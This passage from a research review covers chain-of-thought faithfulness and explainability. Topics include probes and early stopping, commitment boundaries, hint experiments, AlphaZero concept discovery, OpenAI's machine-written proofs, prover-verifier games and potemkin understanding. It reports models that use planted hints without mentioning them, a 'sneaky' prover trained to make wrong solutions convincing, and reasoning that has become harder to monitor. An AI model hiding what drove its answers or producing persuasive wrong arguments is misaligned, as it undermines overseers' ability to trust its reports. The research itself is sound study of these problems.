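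Stopping early can therefore save a lot of computation. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with a threshold of 80%, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The savings depend on the threshold, and the paper's headline figures are up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

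### The commitment boundary

Even when a model needs its written reasoning, it may not need all of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the model settles on an answer. They made the model answer after every sentence and recorded its confidence in that answer. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

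Suppose a model's confidence is 0.25 before it starts reasoning, and 0.27, 0.30, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90 after each of its first five sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.58. Real chains of thought often have one increase that is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The study tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on problems in mathematics, logic and science. On average, the boundary was nearer the middle of the text than the end. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the problem, whereas *Reasoning Theater* emphasises difficulty.

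The two studies may not conflict. Scalena and colleagues left out every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which excluded the easy recall questions for which *Reasoning Theater* found the largest gap. Difficulty may determine whether a model needs to reason in writing, while the model family has more influence on how long it keeps reasoning once it has an answer.

Researchers tested whether the text before the boundary matters more, using gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They changed some of the numbers before the boundary by up to 5 in either direction and forced a new answer.

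| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged when the errors came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when the errors came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison slightly favours the later text, because a model given errors after the boundary could still read the intact reasoning before it, while a model given errors before the boundary saw only the text with errors. The later text still matters somewhat, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues warn that it may have other uses, such as helping with follow-up questions, and that forcing an answer may make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

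Probes were also trained to detect the boundary as the model writes. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, stopping at the first detection cut token use by 39% and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row cut token use by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. The largest reduction in token use across the three models was 55%.

A third study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for a simple rule about difficulty. It used the logit lens on nine models and seven sets of questions to check, after each step, whether the model's activations favoured the correct answer and whether its text had stated that answer. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches the study classified, 58.0% came after the answer had settled, while the model continued to write.

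Agreement was between 70% and 81% for every model on GPQA-Diamond, which fits *Reasoning Theater*. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was about 90% for four models and 13–25% for the other five. Agreement also tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most, though one would expect it to be higher there if models wrote most faithfully when they needed the text. A model that never finds the correct answer counts as in agreement, because neither its activations nor its text contains that answer. High agreement on hard questions can therefore be misleading, so the researchers also analysed right and wrong answers separately.

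### Longer reasoning is not always harder reasoning

If models wrote only as much as they needed, the length of a chain of thought would indicate how much work a problem took. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this on mazes, where they could measure task complexity exactly. They defined a maze's complexity as the number of operations needed to solve it with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising routes first.

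Researchers trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one type, each with a written record of how the A* algorithm searched it. The model learned to write such a record before giving a route, and it solved 80% of new mazes of that type. On these new mazes, the length of its records roughly matched the mazes' complexity.

This relationship disappeared on mazes with a very different structure. The model solved only 5 out of 100 grids with no walls. On some of the easiest, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit without finding a route. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the written reasoning depends on how much a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it requires.

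The model in that study was small and had learned to imitate records of a search, so the result may not apply to large reasoning models trained to find correct answers. There is some evidence that solution length is informative in those models. In the commitment-boundary study, gpt-oss-20b's solutions were more than twice as long when it adopted and then abandoned another answer (688 tokens on average, compared with 306 otherwise).

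Longer reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, reached a peak and then fell. Length made little difference in multiplication, where the model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

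Written reasoning can also omit a cause of the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). These rates combine easier and harder questions, so they don't show whether difficulty makes a difference. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Training the models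 further with rewards for correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 300 MMLU questions and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Overall acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not universal among reasoning models. Young found that training method and model family predicted acknowledgment rates better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints based on someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints that relied on consistency only 35.5%.

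A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Users who see only the final answer may therefore miss information in the chain of thought. But a keyword search can't distinguish text that describes the hint as an influence from text that mentions the hint and dismisses it.

### Reasoning that is necessary but incomplete

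These results do not necessarily contradict *Reasoning Theater*, because the two experiments test different things. *Reasoning Theater* used a probe, which can show when an answer becomes available in the model but not what led to it. On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became available at about the same time as its text reached that answer.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish three properties that a faithful chain of thought should have. In their notation, P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

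- It is sufficient if the text is enough to identify the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the text, is low.
- It is complete if the text captures everything in the prompt that matters for the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C), the further information that the prompt gives about the answer, is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the text would change the answer.

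Suppose a model is answering a difficult chemistry question with four options, and the prompt hints that the answer is B. The model works through a calculation that rules out A and D. It can't decide between B and C, so it follows the hint, but writes that B "seems more consistent with the data". The written reasoning is necessary, because changing the calculation would change the answer, but it is incomplete, because it doesn't mention that the model used the hint to choose between B and C.

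By contrast, the text of the response about the "New World Order" is sufficient because it ends with the right option, but the model probably had the answer before it wrote anything. So the text may be needed on hard questions and still be an unreliable guide to what influenced the answer.

The example also shows a weakness in the formal definition of completeness. If the chemistry text ends by naming B, a reader already knows the answer, and the prompt adds no information about it. The formula therefore gives zero, and the text counts as complete even though it never mentions the hint.

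*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint experiments confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many internal parts, and any description in words has to leave some of it out. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, but it is weaker when the hint changed the answer. Mentioning the hint would take only a few words, and without that mention a reader can't predict how the model would have answered with a different hint.

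### How to check a measure of faithfulness

These disagreements are hard to settle because researchers usually don't know what the model's real reasoning was. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that without this ground truth, every measure of faithfulness is only a proxy.

Most measures of faithfulness either change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, or have a judge read it. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the first approach shows whether the text affects the answer in general, and the second can find gaps and contradictions, but neither shows whether a particular chain of thought matches what the model computed. The same difficulty arose with the rules that models stated for grid puzzles.

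Human judges also have difficulty telling whether written reasoning is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) relies on people to read a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and to label the reasoning faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* expresses doubt that people can judge faithfulness reliably.

Automated classifiers disagree even about whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

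One solution is to construct cases in which the true cause is known. In hint experiments, researchers plant a hint and see the answer change, so they know one influence on the answer but not the rest of the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats constructed cases as important, but notes that their "ground truth" is tied to particular tasks and may not carry over to others. It also concludes that existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable.

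Jia, Benton and Easley's paper shows how difficult it is to validate a measure of faithfulness. They compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. They then checked which of their own measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

Measures of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and the chain of thought ranked the two models in the same order as hint acknowledgment did. Another measure, which compares the model's answers with and without access to its chain of thought, ranked them in the opposite order, and Jia and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable. But acknowledging a hint is a test of completeness, and this measure is meant to test necessity. Jia and colleagues say these properties are independent, so Qwen3-8B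 could mention hints more often and still depend less on its chain of thought. Also, with only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

Evidence from probes needs similar care. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), probes could predict from a model's activations whether its analysis of code contained certain reasoning steps. Classifiers that used only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have detected what the model had just read. This objection does not apply to the earliest predictions in *Reasoning Theater*, which came before the model had written anything. Forced answering also succeeded there, which suggests that the model could use the information the probes found.

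Li, Ma and colleagues also separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an observer can detect a particular behaviour from what the model writes. Even a faithful chain of thought may not help an observer who can't evaluate it. The researchers asked three language models to grade another model's analysis, giving them the code, that model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. For the main model in the study, the graders were right in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right in 53%.

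### Explanation or working notes

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that current chains of thought can mislead, and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Of 1,000 papers they reviewed, 244 treated chain of thought as a way of interpreting models. The hint experiments support their warning, because a reader can't tell from a convincing chain of thought whether it leaves out a decisive influence. Still, the tests that changed numbers before the commitment boundary show that, on some problems, the answer depends heavily on the chain of thought.

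METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more practical view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asks whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, not whether it contains everything relevant to a decision. METR's experiments suggest that it might contain enough. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than a narrative of its reasoning. If this is right, the text should be most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without notes, which fits the results for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond.

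Written reasoning can also be more informative in one model than in the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

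## Explaining work beyond human level: chess concepts and machine-written proofs

In most of the cases so far, people could do the task themselves, which helped them recognise a bad explanation. AI systems now play chess better than any person, and in 2026 a company published hundreds of proofs its model had written for problems mathematicians had not solved. If Olah is right that a system's concepts become alien to people once it passes human level, such systems should be hard to explain.

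### Human concepts in a self-taught chess network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Each probe was a weighted sum of one layer's activations, fitted to predict the value of a concept. One concept equals 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety.

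The probes could recover many of these concepts from the trained network, often much more accurately than from the raw position or from an untrained network. Accuracy typically began to rise after about 32,000 training steps, and increased with layer depth only until about halfway through the network. The piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's estimates were close to those beginners learn.

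A network can therefore arrive at human ideas without human examples. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The match with human concepts also did not always improve as AlphaZero got stronger. For example, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to recover during training and then harder again. When McGrath and colleagues split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

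Some of what the network learns is specific to one training run. In a well-known opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Of four training runs, two gave one reply a probability of 89–93%, and two gave the other 86–89%. Explaining why one network prefers a move may therefore reveal little about chess.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations and searched for directions that could explain AlphaZero's plans:

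1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. These were likely to involve something the network had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse sequences that it had also explored.
3. They looked for a direction that scored the preferred sequence above the worse ones at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for one that scored it below them.
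4. Among the directions that fitted, they chose one that used as few of the activations as possible, by minimising the sum of its absolute weights.

Suppose a layer has only three activations and each sequence has two steps. The preferred sequence gives (0.4, 0.9, 0.2) and then (0.5, 1.1, 0.3), and a worse one gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and then (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Only the second activation is higher for the preferred sequence at both steps, so the direction (0, 1, 0) fits.

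One of the layers they used has 16,384 activations, so a direction can easily fit a single position by chance. To reduce this risk, they applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training improved the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many of these may have been familiar ideas or may have applied to only one position, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people's ability to learn.

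The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions of activity in each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is poorly represented in human games, but people may still know it.

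### Teaching four grandmasters by example

Schut and colleagues then tested 13 of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

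| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. But the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

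A person can follow this explanation of a single plan, but the general concept is harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description would fit many good plans, and they acknowledge that it may not capture the concept fully. They also say it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept.

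The grandmasters never received such a description. Their puzzles had no labels showing which ones belonged together, and the method produces only a direction and a set of examples. They seem to have learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, which is a form of simulatability without a stated rule. In the experiment with the fictitious chemistry, by contrast, people learned nothing useful from the examples but could apply a written definition.

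The chess concepts may have no short description, or there may be one that nobody has found. Schut and colleagues argue that any description in ordinary language will sound like existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

### How much the grandmasters' scores show

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. However, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3, given eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. If each score that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

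The puzzles before and after the lesson were also different. Schut and colleagues assigned them to the two phases at random, but each phase had only four per concept, so one set could easily have been harder than the other.

Practice is another possible explanation, since a grandmaster who has seen a dozen surprising solutions might start looking for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already routinely look for such moves. The experiment had no second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, much as the student network did in the teachability test, so it can't show whether the grandmasters learned a concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and call for a larger study.

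### Checking a proof and understanding it

The grandmasters had to trust that AlphaZero's moves were good, or calculate many continuations themselves. By contrast, anyone with enough patience can check each step of a mathematical proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it, but they may still not see why the theorem is true.

The four-colour theorem made this distinction important. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that smallest map. For each arrangement, the computer verified that any four-colouring of a suitable smaller map would lead to one of the whole map. The smallest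 map that needs five colours therefore can't exist.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense because it was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could go through the whole argument and see that it worked. Belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, much as belief in a scientific result depends on an experiment. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need surveyability to verify a proof, but that an argument can be a proof without it.

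In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour theorem's proof that a proof assistant could check. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Gonthier's version left little doubt that the theorem was true, but it did not make the cases easier for a person to go through. The outline of the proof still fits in a paragraph, so people can understand the strategy while leaving the cases to a machine.

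A proof assistant also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The program would accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. A person has to read the definitions to notice that the statement proved is not Goldbach's conjecture.

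### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

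International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is the much stronger claim that all the zeros apart from a well-understood set have a real part of exactly 1/2. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a post by the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a person who had proved the 7/8 result would get "an instant Fields Medal".

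OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 results were formalised. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about 50% of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

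Some errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mint adds that even when Lean has verified a proof, independent mathematicians still have to assess its assumptions and significance.

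### Whether mathematicians can follow the arguments

The first reactions, from October 2026, suggest that at least some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and formulas, and some results that others had already proved.

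These are individual reports, and nobody appears to have measured how many of the 722 manuscripts experts can follow. The reports also don't show that the arguments themselves are too hard for people to understand, since a badly written paper can contain an idea that is easy to explain once someone has worked it out. Free Press Journal reports that people edited the manuscript on the zeta function for readability, so human editing may solve part of the problem. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

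Appel and Haken's readers could follow the strategy but not check all the cases. By contrast, readers of a manuscript that Lean has verified but nobody can follow have good reason to believe the formal statement, but they may not know which ideas made the proof work or whether those ideas would help with another problem. Mint and Tom's Hardware report concerns that mathematicians may be unable to build on the results.

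Some critics also object that nobody knows how the model arrived at its solutions. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, and it did not publish the prompts. These summaries could be unfaithful, like the chains of thought that leave out a hint. That would not affect whether the proofs are correct, but it would matter to someone who wants to learn how to find such proofs.

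The disagreement is partly about the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the use of AI in mathematical research, rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances the subject. Its statement, reported in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, called for a return to science that "centres human understanding". OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results. According to Fakti.bg, it also says future releases should have better explanations and citations and show more clearly how the proofs depend on one another.

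### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

OpenAI has not published enough about the model to show why some of its manuscripts are hard to read. One possible cause is training that rewards correct results without rewarding clear writing. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in models from the GPT-4 family trained on much easier mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

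They define legibility as how easily a reader can judge whether a solution is correct. This differs from faithfulness, because a solution can be easy to check even if the model found the answer in some other way. They started with a model that had learned from human-written mathematics and trained it on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became highly accurate, but its solutions looked very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them harder to judge.

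To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to convince a smaller one, the verifier. The prover had two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover, it earned one for convincing solutions that were wrong. Training alternated between the two models:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from both roles in earlier rounds.
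2. The prover learned to produce solutions that suited its role and that the new verifier rated highly.

The sneaky role is needed because a verifier that accepts everything would also accept every correct solution. If the verifier scores one wrong solution 0.9 and another 0.4, the sneaky prover earns more for the first, and it earns less than either for a correct solution. The next verifier trains on the errors that fooled the last one. Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate this ideal, because neural networks can't be expected to reach it perfectly.

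Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. The prover ended up more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. It shrank in later rounds but did not disappear.

People also became worse at rejecting the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, whose errors grew more subtle. So although the training made the helpful prover's correct solutions easier to accept, it didn't make people better at detecting errors in general.

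The small verifier stood in for human readers, much as the earlier version of AlphaZero stood in for the grandmasters. If the weaker model could learn a concept or check a solution, people tended to be able to as well, which is useful because testing on a model is much cheaper than testing on people. Every problem in Kirchner and colleagues' study had a known answer, so they could always tell the verifier whether a solution was right. In research mathematics, Lean could do this where a formal proof exists, but the verifier would have to judge arguments that even experts find hard to follow.

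## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

A teacher reads a student's explanation to find out what the student can do. A student who can define a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables can probably also recognise one and write one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference can fail for a language model. They measured how often models misapplied concepts they had defined correctly.

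### Why exams work for people

A short exam is enough to check a person's understanding of a concept, even though it can't include every possible question, because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question reveals the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat understanding of a concept as a function that accepts or rejects each relevant piece of text, including definitions and examples. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their function is entirely correct. If one question is enough, it is a keystone question. A system has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but its function is wrong somewhere, and each case it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin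 villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: some expect lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accept any three-line poem. Suppose also that a program uses the correct 5-7-5 pattern but rejects every poem that starts with the letter M.

| Poem | Correct answer | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | Program |
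|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-8-5, starting with A | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-7-5, starting with M | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |

The first poem is a keystone question because the only people who reject it are those who know the right rule. The program also rejects it and so passes the exam, but it then rejects the second poem, which is a haiku, showing a misunderstanding that no person has.

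An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim that it is valid only in that case, which goes further than their argument requires. The exam would still be valid if models had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as its questions happened to catch them.

Even without this assumption, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But that score does not show that the model can use the concepts in other tasks.

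### A missing rhyme

In one example, Mancoridis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete a four-line ABAB poem that was missing the last word of the third line. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

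A person might give any one of these answers, but the combination is odd. Someone with the wrong idea of ABAB would have defined it wrongly, and someone who misjudged rhymes would have said the two words rhyme. "Soft" sounds like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched it to the neighbouring lines instead of the first line.

In another example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. It then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

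### Testing 32 concepts

The main study covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and this definition served as the keystone question. If the definition was correct, the researchers looked at how the model did on three tasks:

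- Classification: decide whether an example fits the concept. In literature and game theory, half the examples did. For the biases, the examples were 40 Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled.
- Generation: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

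The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they gave a correct definition, their failure rate in applying it was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would correspond to chance, because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The researchers did not double the other two figures, so about 40% of those answers were wrong.

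Averaging the seven models' results within each field shows large differences. The table gives the share of wrong answers, without any doubling.

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, but each model wrote only one example per concept and the conditions were demanding. One task was to construct a 3 × 3 payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A person could define Pareto optimality perfectly and still make a mistake building the table.

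A single definition may also be too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter tests, which also required up to four correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed could answer ten more questions about using the concept. In the conference version, the share that succeeded rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call this gain modest, although the share more than doubled.

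A model that made errors at random on 27% of questions would answer ten in a row correctly only about 4% of the time. The figure of 0.19 therefore suggests that the errors were concentrated in certain concepts or models.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because it has conflicting ideas. To distinguish these, the researchers had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, 2,880 in all. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each item it had written was an example of the concept. A model with conflicting ideas might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then say that they aren't a slant rhyme.

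The average incoherence score was 0.22, which is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. Overall rates ranged from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. On game theory examples alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same idea. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the other seven models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 6% of cases on average. Gemini 2.0 did so in fewer than 5% but misclassified about 27% of the examples in the main study. Conflicting representations therefore don't seem to explain most of its errors, though a model may find its own examples easier to judge than examples written by people.

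A second procedure needs no human labels for the new questions:

1. The model answers a question from the MMLU exam set. If it is right, it writes five more questions about the same concept.
2. It answers each new question, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
3. In a separate query, the same model grades the answers. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a failure.

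In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

The failure rate was 0.62, or about 31% without the doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out wrong answers that the model accepts. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and they count either error as misunderstanding.

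But this reasoning assumes that every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. The instructions told the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so the model may have rejected some answers over minor flaws. A model could also understand a concept but be bad at inserting subtle errors.

### Memorised definitions and disputed labels

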